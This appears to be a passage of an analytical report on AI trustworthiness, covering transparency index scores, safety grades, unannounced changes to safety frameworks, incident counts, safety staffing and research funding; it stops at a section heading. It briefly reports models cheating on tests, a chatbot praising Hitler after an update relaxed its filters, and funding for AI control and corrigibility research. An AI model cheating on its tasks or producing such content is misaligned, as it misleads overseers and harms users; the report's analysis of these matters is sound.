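The Foundation Model Transparency Index is a regular audit of what AI companies disclose about their foundation models, which are general-purpose models that other products are built on. It has 100 yes-or-no indicators. In the 2025 edition, 34 concern what goes into a model, such as data and computing power, 30 concern the model itself, including its capabilities and risks, and 36 concern what happens after release. A company gets one point for each yes, so naming the company whose computers trained the model counts as much as publishing the results of risk tests.

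In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) scored 13 companies on one flagship model each. Seven companies wrote their own reports on the indicators, and the team compiled reports on the other six from public documents. Two team members then scored each indicator independently. They agreed on 89.4 per cent of the 1,300 decisions and settled the rest by discussion. The companies could then correct the record or add to it, which raised their scores by almost 10 points on average.

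The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 41 in 2025. IBM's 95 was the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney, which makes an image generator, got 14 each. Companies disclosed least about the properties of their training data, where they earned 15 per cent of the available points. Twelve of the 13 published results of capability tests, but only four published results of pre-release risk tests when the model came out. None disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the questions in its capability tests.

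### How much of the 17-point fall is like for like

The 2024 and 2025 averages cover different companies. Only nine companies appear in both years:

| Company | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 64 | 95 | +31 |
| Writer | 56 | 72 | +16 |
| Amazon | 41 | 39 | −2 |
| Anthropic | 51 | 46 | −5 |
| Google | 47 | 41 | −6 |
| AI21 Labs | 67 to 75 | 66 | −1 to −9 |
| OpenAI | 49 | 35 | −14 |
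| Meta | 60 | 31 | −29 |
| Mistral | 55 | 18 | −37 |

(The range for AI21 Labs is there because Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's website, puts its fall only at less than 10 points.)

The nine companies scored in both years averaged about 55 in 2024 and 49 in 2025, a fall of 5 or 6 points. The rest of the 17-point fall in the overall average comes from changes in which companies the index covered. Five companies that had averaged a little over 60 left. Four companies that had never been scored before (DeepSeek, Alibaba, xAI and Midjourney) averaged 21.5, and adding them lowered the overall average from 49 to 41, about half of the total fall.

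Even the 5 or 6 points are not strictly comparable, because only nine of the 100 indicators stayed the same. Wan and colleagues wrote 55 new ones and adapted the other 36 from old ones, often making them stricter. In earlier years, a company could earn a point by describing its model's capabilities as vaguely as "text generation", but in 2025 it had to list the capabilities it had specifically trained for. A company that published the same information in both years could therefore have lost points. Some changes helped companies. A developer that lacks a piece of information, such as the energy its cloud provider used, can now usually earn the point by admitting this and naming who has it.

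The way the team collected information also changed. All nine companies wrote their own reports in 2024, but Anthropic and Mistral did not in 2025. Reports that the team compiled scored about half as much on average as those that companies wrote, partly because companies can disclose facts that outsiders could not have found. Without Anthropic and Mistral, the average fall shrinks to 2 points at most, but that small figure depends on large gains at IBM and Writer, as the other five companies all lost points. Excluding Anthropic and Mistral also understates the industry's retreat from disclosure, because declining to write a report is part of that retreat. According to Stanford CRFM, 74 per cent of the companies that the team contacted in 2024 agreed to submit reports, and only 30 per cent did in 2025.

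The clearest evidence of a decline comes from individual companies' disclosures, which worsened in ways that changes to the scoring rules do not explain. In 2024 AI21 Labs disclosed the size of its training data and OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider, but neither did so in 2025. Meta's technical report for Llama 2 set out which kinds of content the model should not produce, and Meta published no such report for Llama 4. Anyone could download Mistral's 2024 flagship model, but its 2025 flagship was closed, and the company no longer earned any points for disclosing what went into it.

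Over the longer period from 2023 to 2025, however, the average score of the six companies in all three editions rose from 36 to 43. Meta and OpenAI fell from first and second among the six to last and second to last, but AI21 Labs and Amazon gained far more than those two lost. Some of the rise may be due to better searching. In 2023 the team had to find all the information itself, while for the 2025 edition it also used an AI agent, which found relevant material that people had missed on an average of 13 indicators per company.

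### Who discloses and who does not

The differences between companies are much larger than the changes from year to year. The four companies that sell mainly to other businesses averaged 68 points, and the seven that serve both businesses and consumers averaged 30. Wan and colleagues suggest that business customers ask for more information because they take on some of the risk when they build a model into their own products. This is plausible, but with only four companies in one group, it is hard to separate the effect of customer type from other differences between the companies.

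Developers whose models anyone can download also scored higher, averaging 50 against 35 for the others. IBM and AI21 Labs account for all of that advantage, since the other three (Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta) averaged about 30. Companies disclosed the least about computing power for the models that probably used the most of it, so outsiders know least about the systems whose capabilities have been growing fastest.

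### Grades for companies' safety practices

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers what companies do about risk as well as what they disclose. The institute is a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. For the Summer 2026 edition, its staff gathered evidence up to 3 June on nine companies, covering 37 indicators in six domains, such as risk assessment and current harms. They also sent each company a survey, which five answered.

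The final score is based on judgement rather than counting. Seven outside experts read the evidence and gave each company a letter grade in the domains they knew about. They could weigh the indicators within a domain as they liked. The institute converted the letters into numbers, with 4.0 for an A and 0 for an F, averaged the reviewers' grades in each domain, and then averaged the six domains. The table shows the results next to the 2025 transparency scores.

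| Company | Overall grade | Existential safety | Transparency score, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | D+ | 46 |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | D+ | 35 |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | D | 41 (Google) |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | F | 31 |
| Z.ai | D− (0.88) | F | not scored |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− (0.87) | F | 26 (Alibaba) |
| xAI | F (0.65) | F | 14 |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | 32 |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | 18 |

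The existential-safety grade measures how well a company has prepared for extreme risks from future systems that match or exceed human abilities. It covers the company's strategy, its monitoring of models in internal use, its safety research and its support for outside researchers. The reviewers found that even the top three companies had no explicit strategy and scored above the rest mainly because of their safety research.

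Small differences between grades mean little. OpenAI's grade fell from C+ to C after the winter edition, but its score is 0.02 short of a C+, and a few individual marks one step higher would have closed the gap. (One passage in the report does give it a C+.) The institute keeps individual marks confidential, so readers cannot see how much the reviewers disagreed. Comparisons between editions are also less exact because one of the seven reviewers and two of the indicators were new.

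Eight companies are in both indices, and they rank in a similar order, with a correlation (ρ) of about 0.79. DeepSeek is the main exception, ranking fourth of the eight for transparency and seventh for safety practices. Both indices depend heavily on public documents, so their agreement may partly reflect how much each company publishes. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it is hard to tell a company with poor practices from one that says little about good ones. However, its ranking fits the cheating tests in the previous section, which did not depend on what the companies chose to publish. OpenAI and Anthropic did best on those tests, Google's results were mixed and xAI did badly.

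The index's publisher, the Future of Life Institute, is not neutral. It runs public campaigns on AI under the slogan "Fighting for a human future" and presents the index as a way to put reputational pressure on companies. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, several of the reviewers share the institute's concerns about advanced AI. One indicator records whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe, and another records whether it answered the institute's survey. A company could decline both and still be careful with its models. A panel with different views might well have given higher grades. The ranking of the companies is probably more reliable than the grades themselves, because a strict reviewer would grade every company lower.

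Mistral told Axios that the index penalises open models like its own. It argued that businesses that download a model can decide how to deploy it and add the safety controls they need, and that independent scrutiny of open models is a check on a few companies deciding in private what is safe. This is a fair point about safeguards that depend on how a model is used, but it does not explain why Mistral has no published safety framework, which a company can write whether or not its models are open.

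### Weakened commitments to pause

Several developers once promised to stop work unilaterally if their models approached certain danger thresholds. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or dropped such promises. Anthropic's new policy is to consider a pause, depending on what its competitors do. OpenAI's policy lets it adjust its requirements if competitors behave differently, and Google DeepMind removed the pause commitments that earlier versions of its framework contained. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development, but only if other leading companies, including those in China, stopped at the same time under terms everyone could verify.

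Companies can argue that pausing alone achieves little if a less careful rival takes the lead. The institute's reviewers reply that if every promise depends on what other companies do, nobody has a reason to go first and standards fall everywhere. The two sides disagree mainly about whether a pause by one leading company would change how the rest behave, and the index contains no evidence on that. It has clearly become harder for outsiders to hold a company to its word. They could have checked a promise to stop at a fixed threshold against test results, but a promise that depends on competitors also depends on the company's own view of them.

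### Changes that companies do not announce

The pause commitments attracted attention, but most changes to safety frameworks are smaller. In these documents, developers set out which capabilities they consider dangerous, how they will test for them and what they will do if a model has them. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, examined how many of the changes companies disclosed in their own accounts of revisions, such as changelogs or blog posts.

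Zhu divided each framework into individual commitments, found the matching commitment in the next version and recorded whether the company had kept, strengthened, weakened, removed or moved it. A change counted as material if it altered what the commitment covered, when it applied, who was responsible, how binding it was, what the company would disclose or what would follow. Zhu then classed each material change as announced, partly announced or silent. A partly announced change is one where the company mentions the type of commitment but leaves the reader to find out what happened to it. This gives two versions of what Zhu calls the silent revision rate:

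strict rate = (silent + partly announced) / all material changes

lenient rate = silent / all material changes

The eight revisions that came with an account from the company contained 392 material changes, of which the companies announced 140, partly announced 134 and did not mention 118. The rate of unannounced changes is therefore 64 per cent if it includes partly announced changes (the strict rate) and 30 per cent if it does not (the lenient rate). xAI published no account of any of its four revisions, so they have no rate.

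Google DeepMind's framework has a threshold for AI that greatly speeds up research and development. An earlier version gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 pace as an example, but the next version dropped the number. The company's announcement described the framework's capability levels as "sharpened". Anthropic did explain at length why it had loosened its commitments to act alone, the change that the institute's reviewers criticised. But its account omitted 27 of the revision's 86 material changes, including the removal of a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards.

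Seventy-five per cent of the changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated a commitment. That figure excludes 173 new commitments, a third of which came from a single revision by Meta. If every new commitment counts as a strengthening, weakenings make up just under half of all material changes. Neither percentage shows whether the frameworks became weaker overall, because one deleted threshold could matter more than ten new procedures.

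Companies were also less open about weakenings than about strengthenings. By the strict measure, 70 per cent of weakenings were silent, compared with 52 per cent of strengthenings, and seven of the eight revisions showed a difference in the same direction. If weakenings and strengthenings were equally likely to be silent, at least seven of the eight would show this pattern about 3.5 per cent of the time. Zhu does not conclude that companies hid anything. The people who write a changelog may describe the new policies they worked on and overlook what disappeared.

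The study's main weakness is its coding. Versions of Claude, an AI model made by one of the companies in the study, did the first pass and all the independent checks, and Zhu was the only human coder. The models often disagreed with Zhu about whether a change was announced or only partly announced. In a sample of 50 commitments, Zhu's codes gave a strict rate of 58 per cent, and those of two other Claude models gave 52 and 55. The finding that many changes go unannounced is therefore more reliable than the exact figure. Zhu has published all the documents and codes.

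A marked-up copy that shows every edit largely solves the problem of unannounced changes. Anthropic publishes one for most of its revisions, but not for the one with 86 changes. Zhu checked a revision that had a marked-up copy and found all five material changes marked in it. Anthropic's written summaries of that revision wholly or partly omitted two of the five. California's law on frontier AI requires large developers to publish a changed framework with a justification within 30 days, but a company can justify a revision in general terms without listing what it changed.

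### Which test results developers publish

The *AI Index Report 2026*, from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), examined which benchmark results developers had reported for seven leading models. Six of the models had results on at least one of nine well-known capability benchmarks. Only three (GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Mistral 3 Large) had a result on any of nine responsible AI benchmarks, which cover topics such as bias, security, factual accuracy and manipulation. Across all seven models, developers had reported 36 of 63 possible capability results and five of 63 possible responsible AI results.

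Despite the empty places in the table, developers do test for safety. Stanford HAI points out that companies run internal tests and hire people to attack their models, but rarely report the results on benchmarks that allow comparison. They may also have good reasons to avoid some of the nine benchmarks. One of them is BBQ, whose accuracy score, as described earlier, has more in common with tests of reasoning than with other tests of bias. Customers would therefore not necessarily learn much from a full table. Mistral is one of the three companies with a result in the table, and it still came last in the safety index.

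Still, the imbalance matches what Wan and colleagues found with a different method and different companies. Firms have a commercial reason to publish capability results, while disclosing a risk could help someone sue them. An outsider who relied on company announcements would learn far more about new models' capabilities than about their safety. To answer questions like those in the previous two sections, the outsider would have to run the tests.

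### Why incident counts are not failure rates

The AI Incident Database collects cases in which an AI system caused harm or nearly did. Human editors decide which submissions to include. According to Stanford HAI, the database recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024 and fewer than 100 a year until 2022. The count evidently depends a great deal on who collects the incidents and how. A monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, collects incidents automatically from news in many languages. It counted 435 in January 2026 alone, more than the AI Incident Database recorded in all of 2025.

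As the first section noted, a rise in reported incidents can reflect more use as well as worse systems. It can also reflect more complete recording:

recorded incidents = amount of use × rate of harm × share of incidents recorded.

The number of incidents in the AI Incident Database grew by 55 per cent between 2024 and 2025. If the editors recorded the same share of incidents in both years, the rate of harm per use fell by 22 per cent if use doubled, and rose by 29 per cent if use grew by a fifth. If use doubled but the recorded share halved because editors could not keep up, the rate rose by 55 per cent. Nobody knows which case is closest to the truth. The share could have moved in either direction, since journalists now write more about AI but may no longer report familiar kinds of failure. The database also covers English-language media and prominent cases best.

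Incidents also differ in type. In July 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok praised Adolf Hitler after an update relaxed its filters, which was clearly a failure of the system. In another case, fraudsters used AI-generated videos of the Chinese actor Jin Dong to persuade fans that they were in a private relationship with him. This was a failure of safety in the broad sense but not of reliability, because the video software did what the fraudsters wanted. A single entry may also represent one victim or thousands.

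A survey at least covers a known number of organisations. Stanford HAI and the consulting firm McKinsey asked business leaders about AI incidents in 2024 and 2025, and in both years 8 per cent reported having had any. Among the organisations affected, however, the share with three to five incidents rose from 30 to 50 per cent. This could mean that some companies use AI much more heavily than before and therefore see more go wrong, but it could also mean that their systems got worse or their staff got better at noticing problems. The survey did not cover China, and it too lacks data on how much the organisations used AI.

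Developers could supply much of the missing data. They know how many requests their models handle, but Wan and colleagues found that none of the 13 companies published detailed statistics on the use of its flagship model. With those figures and a consistent rule for reporting incidents, researchers could estimate failure rates for at least the more visible kinds of harm. Until then, rising incident counts show that more harm is being reported, and the incident records give regulators and developers examples to learn from.

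### Openness about a poor system

A transparency score measures how much a company discloses, not how trustworthy its models are. IBM earned a point in the transparency index for publishing its model's scores on several kinds of risk, which ranged from 0.81 for leaking personal information to 0.87 for deception, where higher is safer, but it would have earned the same point if the scores had been 0.2. A company that discloses less also doesn't necessarily have worse models. OpenAI's transparency score fell by 14 points between 2024 and 2025, yet its GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least in Gray Swan's tests.

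Disclosure lets other people find out whether a system should be relied on. Outsiders can repeat a risk test if the developer publishes its code and prompts, but only IBM did so. If a developer discloses which test questions were in the training data, outsiders can tell a real gain in capability from a memorised answer. If it lists every change to its safety framework, an auditor can check its conduct against its original promises, not only the latest version. Secrecy therefore weakens all the other evidence about trustworthiness, even when the system is good.

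Companies have commercial, security and legal reasons for withholding information. Google told the transparency team that exact figures for computing power, combined with other details, could reveal trade secrets and help people with bad intentions reconstruct its methods. Details about training data could make it easier to plant harmful material there, and copyright lawsuits also discourage companies from being open about their data. These concerns are reasonable for some indicators but do not explain most of the gaps. Eight companies, including Google, described how they protect their models from theft, which might seem at least as sensitive. A competitor or an attacker would probably gain less from a list of changes to a safety policy.

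Companies could also share some information with outside examiners without publishing it. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that a White House task force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. An auditor could inspect training data or figures on computing in confidence, which would answer much of Google's objection. The public would have to rely on the auditor's independence, however.

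## How much money and research goes into trustworthiness, and who pays

AI companies and a few wealthy donors provide much of the money for independent auditors and for researchers who test AI systems or look for ways to make them safer. Philanthropic funders gave about $570 million in 2025, roughly 0.2 per cent of that year's private investment in AI in the United States, and expect to give about $1.85 billion in 2026. Outsiders know little about what companies spend on the safety of their own models, so it is hard to tell whether trustworthiness research gets a growing or a shrinking share of all spending on AI.

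### How many people work on AI safety

One estimate for 2025 gives about 600 full-time equivalents in technical AI safety and 500 in related work such as policy and advocacy, counting two half-time workers as one. Its author listed 119 organisations, looked at their team pages, LinkedIn profiles and publications, and made an intuitive guess of the staff at each. At AI companies, the estimate includes only teams that work full-time on safety or on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. It gives Google DeepMind 30 people, though one reader thought the number was over 40.

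In March 2026, Olson counted the people responsible for making AI safe at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI (*Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*). According to Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, she found roughly 373 among more than 11,000 employees, or 3.4 per cent. About 200 of them were at OpenAI and two or three at xAI.

Mentat objects that the count doesn't clearly define safety work. An engineer who trains a model to admit uncertainty, for example, may belong to a product team. If one in 30 of the employees not counted did work of that kind, counting them would nearly double the total.

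Growth rates are also uncertain. In the 2025 estimate, the number of technical safety researchers rises by 21 per cent a year. A reader compared this with OpenAI, which grew from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000, and guessed that work on capabilities was growing by 30 to 40 per cent a year, which would mean safety research is falling behind. But the 21 per cent is probably too low, because the author assumed that every organisation had always been its present size. The estimate therefore counts 30 safety researchers at Google DeepMind in every year since 2010, which inflates the early totals and lowers the growth rate.

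The same author's estimate for 2022 was 300 technical researchers and 100 others. The estimated number of technical researchers then grew from 300 to 600 in three years, or 26 per cent a year, and the estimated total grew from 400 to 1,100, or 40 per cent a year. Those rates may be too high, since the later list is more complete. The headcounts therefore don't show whether safety research is growing more slowly than capability research or just as fast.

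### Whether research follows new capabilities

Papers are easier to count than people, but companies choose which papers to publish. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* measures the safety share of companies' publications. Its author considers the measurement accurate but doubts how well it reflects the safety share of all their research. Suppose a company has 100 safety projects and 900 capability projects, and publishes papers on 50 of the safety projects and 45 of the capability projects. Safety would then make up 53 per cent of its papers but 10 per cent of its projects.

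There is better evidence on when researchers take up a topic. *From Interpretability to Control* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) classifies all 144 papers in the proceedings of TrustNLP, a yearly workshop on trustworthy language technology, by subject. A paper could count under several subjects. One author labelled each paper from its title and abstract, and two AI models did the same independently. All three agreed completely on 60 per cent of the papers, and that author decided the rest.

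| Subject | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | 0 | 0 | 6 | 5 | 14 | 13 |
| Robustness | 0 | 0 | 6 | 5 | 8 | 8 |
| Fairness and bias | 2 | 3 | 6 | 6 | 7 | 6 |
| Explainability | 5 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 13 |
| Ethics and safety | 0 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| Privacy | 1 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Gupta and colleagues conclude that research on trust follows developments in AI capability. Their clearest case is the 2023 workshop, the first after ChatGPT's release, when the number of papers on truthfulness and the number on robustness each rose from zero to six. The workshop also grew that year, from 8 papers to 28, but growth alone is unlikely to explain the rise. If robustness had always accounted for 6 in every 28 papers, the chance of finding none among the roughly 16 papers of the first two years would have been only about 2 per cent.

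The pattern is less convincing for later years. Important models have come out almost every year, so any change of subject would have followed one. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that they identified the pattern in retrospect. They also describe a stable lag of several months, but data from an annual workshop are too coarse to measure it precisely.

Some delay is unavoidable, since researchers could hardly study why chatbots invent facts before people had chatbots. Delay becomes a problem if new models arrive faster than researchers can examine the old ones. The workshop's records do not show whether that has happened, or what share of all AI research concerns trustworthiness. The records do seem typical of language research, since about 2,000 papers on trust from four larger conferences covered a similar mix of subjects.

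### What philanthropic funders give

The most complete list of funders is Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026). Manifund, an online platform where people publicly post funding proposals, is also one of the funders. The table gives the bulletin's figures as of 1 November 2026, in millions of dollars. The last column shows which funders accept applications at any time on any relevant subject.

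| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | General applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 | No |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 | No |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 | No |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 | No |
| Astralis Foundation | not given | 100 | No |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 64 | Yes |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 45 | Yes |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | 15 | 40 | No |
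| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 20 | No |
| Four smaller funders | 7 | 33 | Yes |
| Total | 566 | 1,852 | |

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, mainly gives away the fortune of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that the organization committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (such as training people to enter the field) in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and is on track to commit over $1 billion in 2026. It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone, about as much as in all of 2025.

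Manifund's $409 million for 2025 is higher because it combines two of Coefficient's funds, one of which covers global catastrophic risks in general. But Coefficient's public database leaves out some large grants, including $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation.

Some commitments also cover several years of spending. In 2026 Coefficient's grantmakers recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems that might misbehave, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI. These grants total at least $138 million but will pay for only about $58 million of work a year, so part of the jump in 2026 is money for 2027 and 2028.

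The figures for other funders are less certain. The OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, announced in June that it was finalising more than $130 million in grants for "AI resilience", but by November it had not published a list of recipients. The table's $250 million for the foundation is Manifund's estimate. The July version of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) projected about $350 million for Longview, which advises wealthy donors, by doubling the amount added to a running total on Longview's website in the first half of the year. The November version uses $200 million, a target from hiring materials that Longview has since taken down.

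Double counting has a smaller effect on the total. Coefficient partly funds grants made by BlueDot Impact, a training organisation, and another fund on the list sends some money through Manifund. Removing all the overlaps of this kind that Manifund describes would lower the 2026 total by about 1 per cent. Moskovitz also gives through the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Lightcone Commons. If Coefficient's billion already included those gifts, counting them only once would lower the total by about 3 per cent.

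A larger uncertainty is how much of the money pays for research. BlueDot has spent $5.7 million on grants for people changing careers, and the funders behind Lightcone Commons decided to give $275,000 to Manifold Markets, a site where people bet on future events. Some of the money isn't for AI at all. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*, which sorts the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grantees by their websites, estimates that 86 per cent of the fund's money went to AI. *Trace*, Manifund's database of past grants, can't settle how much goes to research, because it relies mostly on AI to label the purpose of each grant and on guesses for funders that don't report their donations.

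The largest funders mainly want to prevent catastrophes, so their totals are a poor measure of how much work goes into problems like making an airline's booking agent behave consistently. Companies have a commercial reason to pay for that work themselves, because customers want reliable agents. They have less reason to pay for research that mostly benefits the public, such as independent checks of their claims.

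### A share of 0.1 per cent or 10 per cent

Stanford HAI put private investment in AI in the United States at $285.9 billion in 2025. Philanthropic funding for AI safety appears to be tiny by comparison, but the ratio depends heavily on the figures used.

| Money for safety | Compared with | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient's commitments in 2025 ($351 million) | US private AI investment in 2025 | 0.12% |
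| All listed funders in 2025 ($566 million) | US private AI investment in 2025 | 0.20% |
| All listed funders, expected in 2026 ($1.85 billion) | US private AI investment in 2025 | 0.65% |
| All listed funders, expected in 2026 ($1.85 billion) | One developer's computing costs in 2026 (about $17.9 billion) | 10% |

The last row uses Anthropic's costs. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026), the company spent $8.9 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, and the table doubles this to estimate the full-year cost.

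All four shares understate how much of AI research concerns safety. The denominators count investment, which pays for data centres, sales teams and products as well as research, and much of it goes unspent for some time. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion. The numerators leave out safety work that companies and governments pay for.

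However, the trend in this ratio is more informative than its level if one uses the same two series each year. Stanford HAI's previous edition put US private AI investment in 2024 at $109.1 billion, and Coefficient's commitments for AI safety equalled 0.15 per cent of that. In 2025 Coefficient more than doubled its commitments, but investment grew faster, and the ratio fell to 0.12 per cent. If Coefficient commits $1 billion in 2026, the ratio will be higher than in 2024 unless private investment exceeds about $650 billion. The complaint that safety gets a shrinking share was therefore true of Coefficient, the largest funder, in 2025, but may well not be in 2026.

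### Spending by companies and governments

Anthropic had to disclose much more about its finances when it applied in October 2026 to sell shares to the public. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the company as a public benefit corporation, which must balance its shareholders' financial interests with the interests of the people it affects and a stated public purpose. Anthropic's stated purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. This duty does not require the company to spend any particular amount on safety.

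The filing's headline figures, $16.3 billion in revenue and $8.9 billion for computing and infrastructure in half a year, do not separate safety research from other work. The same computers can train models and test them for dangerous behaviour. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic wanted to sound like a normal company and played down its willingness to bear real costs for safety. If so, investors who relied on the filing would underestimate how much the company is prepared to spend on safety.

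Even a company that wanted to publish its safety spending would have to decide what counts. Training an agent not to cheat on its tasks, for example, makes it both safer and more useful to customers. The company could report a large safety budget by including all such training, or a very small one by counting only work with no commercial value. Reporting how many staff and how much computing are devoted to safety, under a published definition, would be more useful than reporting a single sum of money.

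By a rough calculation, the missing figures could be large. If each of the 373 people in Olson's count cost $1 million a year in pay and computing, the total would be $373 million, about two-thirds as much as all the philanthropic funding in the table for 2025. The $1 million is an assumption, but pay at these companies is high and safety experiments on large models are expensive.

Government programmes are smaller than the largest private ones. The UK's AI Security Institute runs the Alignment Project, a pooled fund of over £27 million. Its backers include Schmidt Sciences, Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business. Their individual contributions are not public, so the government's share is unclear. ARIA, the British agency for high-risk research, announced £59 million in 2024 for a programme on mathematical guarantees of safety. Canada launched its AI safety institute the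 same year with C$50 million over five years, less than a quarter of what Coefficient approved for Resolution alone.

In the United States, the defence research agency DARPA and the National Science Foundation run AI Forge, which funds university research on interpretability, control, robustness and assurance. Its current round offers one-year awards of about $1.5 million. The European Union pays for much of its research on trustworthy AI through general science programmes, so it is hard to separate out a total.

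Contributions of computing power also make funding harder to compare. In October 2026 the chipmaker NVIDIA promised computing power that it valued at $250 million over five years for British research on the safety and security of AI agents. That would be $50 million a year, far more than the Alignment Project has. But the value depends on the price NVIDIA puts on its own product, and researchers can't use computing power to pay salaries.

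### An open call for proposals

The clearest example of competitive funding is the 2026 call for the Science of Trustworthy AI programme at Schmidt Sciences, a foundation funded by Wendy Schmidt and Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google. Its research agenda has three aims:

- The first is to find out why models that have had safety training still learn goals that fail when conditions change, and to forecast such failures before a model is in use.
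- The second is to develop better tests and remedies. Tests should measure what they claim to measure, predict behaviour in real use and stay informative even when developers train models to pass them. Remedies should change what a model has learned and not only what it writes.
- The third is to supervise systems that are more capable than the people checking them, for example by having two models debate in front of a weaker judge, and to deal with risks that arise when many agents interact.

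The agenda, which Schmidt Sciences also posted on LessWrong, breaks these aims into dozens of questions. One is how to estimate the chance of a serious failure so rare that it may never occur in a test. Another is when a weaker supervisor can reliably train a stronger system.

Applicants could ask for up to $1 million in the first tier, or for $1 million to $5 million or more in the second. Funding in both tiers was for one to three years. Schmidt Sciences was most interested in ambitious second-tier projects, and among these it gave priority to projects that would be the lead researcher's main occupation. It preferred collaborations between several laboratories. Universities, national laboratories, institutes, non-profit organisations and individuals anywhere in the world could apply.

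The call also offered successful applicants resources that academics often lack: funding for computing or time on Schmidt Sciences' own machines, credits for commercial frontier models, and help from software engineers. Indirect costs, such as buildings and administration, could not exceed 10 per cent. This lets more of the foundation's money go directly to research, but it may discourage some institutions. A university that normally adds 50 per cent to a project's direct costs would have to find $400,000 elsewhere for every $1 million of research.

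Staff and outside reviewers judged the proposals on rigour, likely impact, feasibility, team, cost and fit with the agenda. The call also listed common reasons for rejection. One was not stating what researchers would learn if the project failed. Another was proposing a benchmark without a credible argument that it measures the right thing and would still do so once developers optimised for it. If reviewers enforced the benchmark requirement, they would screen out many of the weaknesses that Ren, Desai and others found in existing safety tests.

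The process is slow. The call closed on 17 May, and Schmidt Sciences promised decisions in the summer. According to Manifund, it had announced no awards by 1 November, though it may have told the winners privately. Frontier models changed a good deal in those five and a half months.

### Invited grants, panels and regranting

Funders that accept general applications account for only about $142 million of the money expected in 2026, or 8 per cent. Macroscopic, a Swiss non-profit, does not respond to most proposals, and the OpenAI Foundation has no application process for AI safety work. Outside applicants can get somewhat more than the 8 per cent, because Coefficient also has open calls for training programmes and events. In September it began a search for people to found new safety organisations, with funding from $200,000 to more than $200 million.

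Coefficient finds most of its grantees itself and now decides quickly. A typical grant needs approval from only one person besides the staff member who investigated it. Twelve days after first talking to Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields Medal winner, Coefficient approved $10 million for an institute he will set up to bring leading mathematicians into AI safety. Coefficient argues that money is worth more now than in two years, because powerful AI may arrive within a few years and organisations need time to hire and plan.

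When funders decide quickly, fewer people get a chance to spot a bad idea. Invitations also depend on whom the funder already knows, so a careful researcher without connections may only be able to apply through public calls. But for an experienced group with an urgent project, a five-month wait could do more harm than the lack of a second opinion.

Coefficient considers its own staff time, not money, the main limit on its work, and it believes there are more promising projects than people to carry them out. Small open funds, however, have supported only a small share of their applicants. A $1 million round run by grantmaking.ai, an initiative housed at Manifund, attracted 581 applications. Reviewers endorsed 91 of them, but the money covered only 33. A fund for research on corrigibility, the property of an AI system that lets people correct it or switch it off, gave its first grants to eight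 of more than 100 applicants. Not every rejected project deserved support, but the 91 endorsements suggest that the field has too few small grants even though it has more large grants than suitable recipients.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) uses a panel of part-time recommenders to propose grants. They estimate how much good each additional sum would do at each organisation, and software turns the estimates into proposed grants. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, has long provided the fund's money, and Moskovitz joined as a second funder in 2026. In that year's main round, twelve recommenders worked in three tracks called Main, Freedom and Fairness. They recommended $63.1 million for 114 organisations, more than twice the upper end of the fund's forecast. The Freedom track was supposed to distribute $2 million to $4 million and ended up with $31.2 million.

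Ethan Ashkie, who runs the company that organises the rounds, admitted that the process with more judges had caused confusion, delays and a backlash from some evaluators. Some applications that evaluators had recommended did not go forward. SFF has since set up an advisory panel of nine outside organisations to comment on disputed grants, but the panel cannot approve or veto them.

Manifund gives budgets to individual experts, called regrantors, who decide which grants to make. Its *Regranting in 2026* cites the $143,000 that four people gave in August 2023 to start the research group Timaeus. Timaeus later merged with Resolution, the recipient of Coefficient's $160 million. The example shows that a small early grant can lead to something much bigger, but Manifund chose it to raise money for the programme, so it doesn't indicate how the average regrant turned out.

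### A few donors with ties to AI companies

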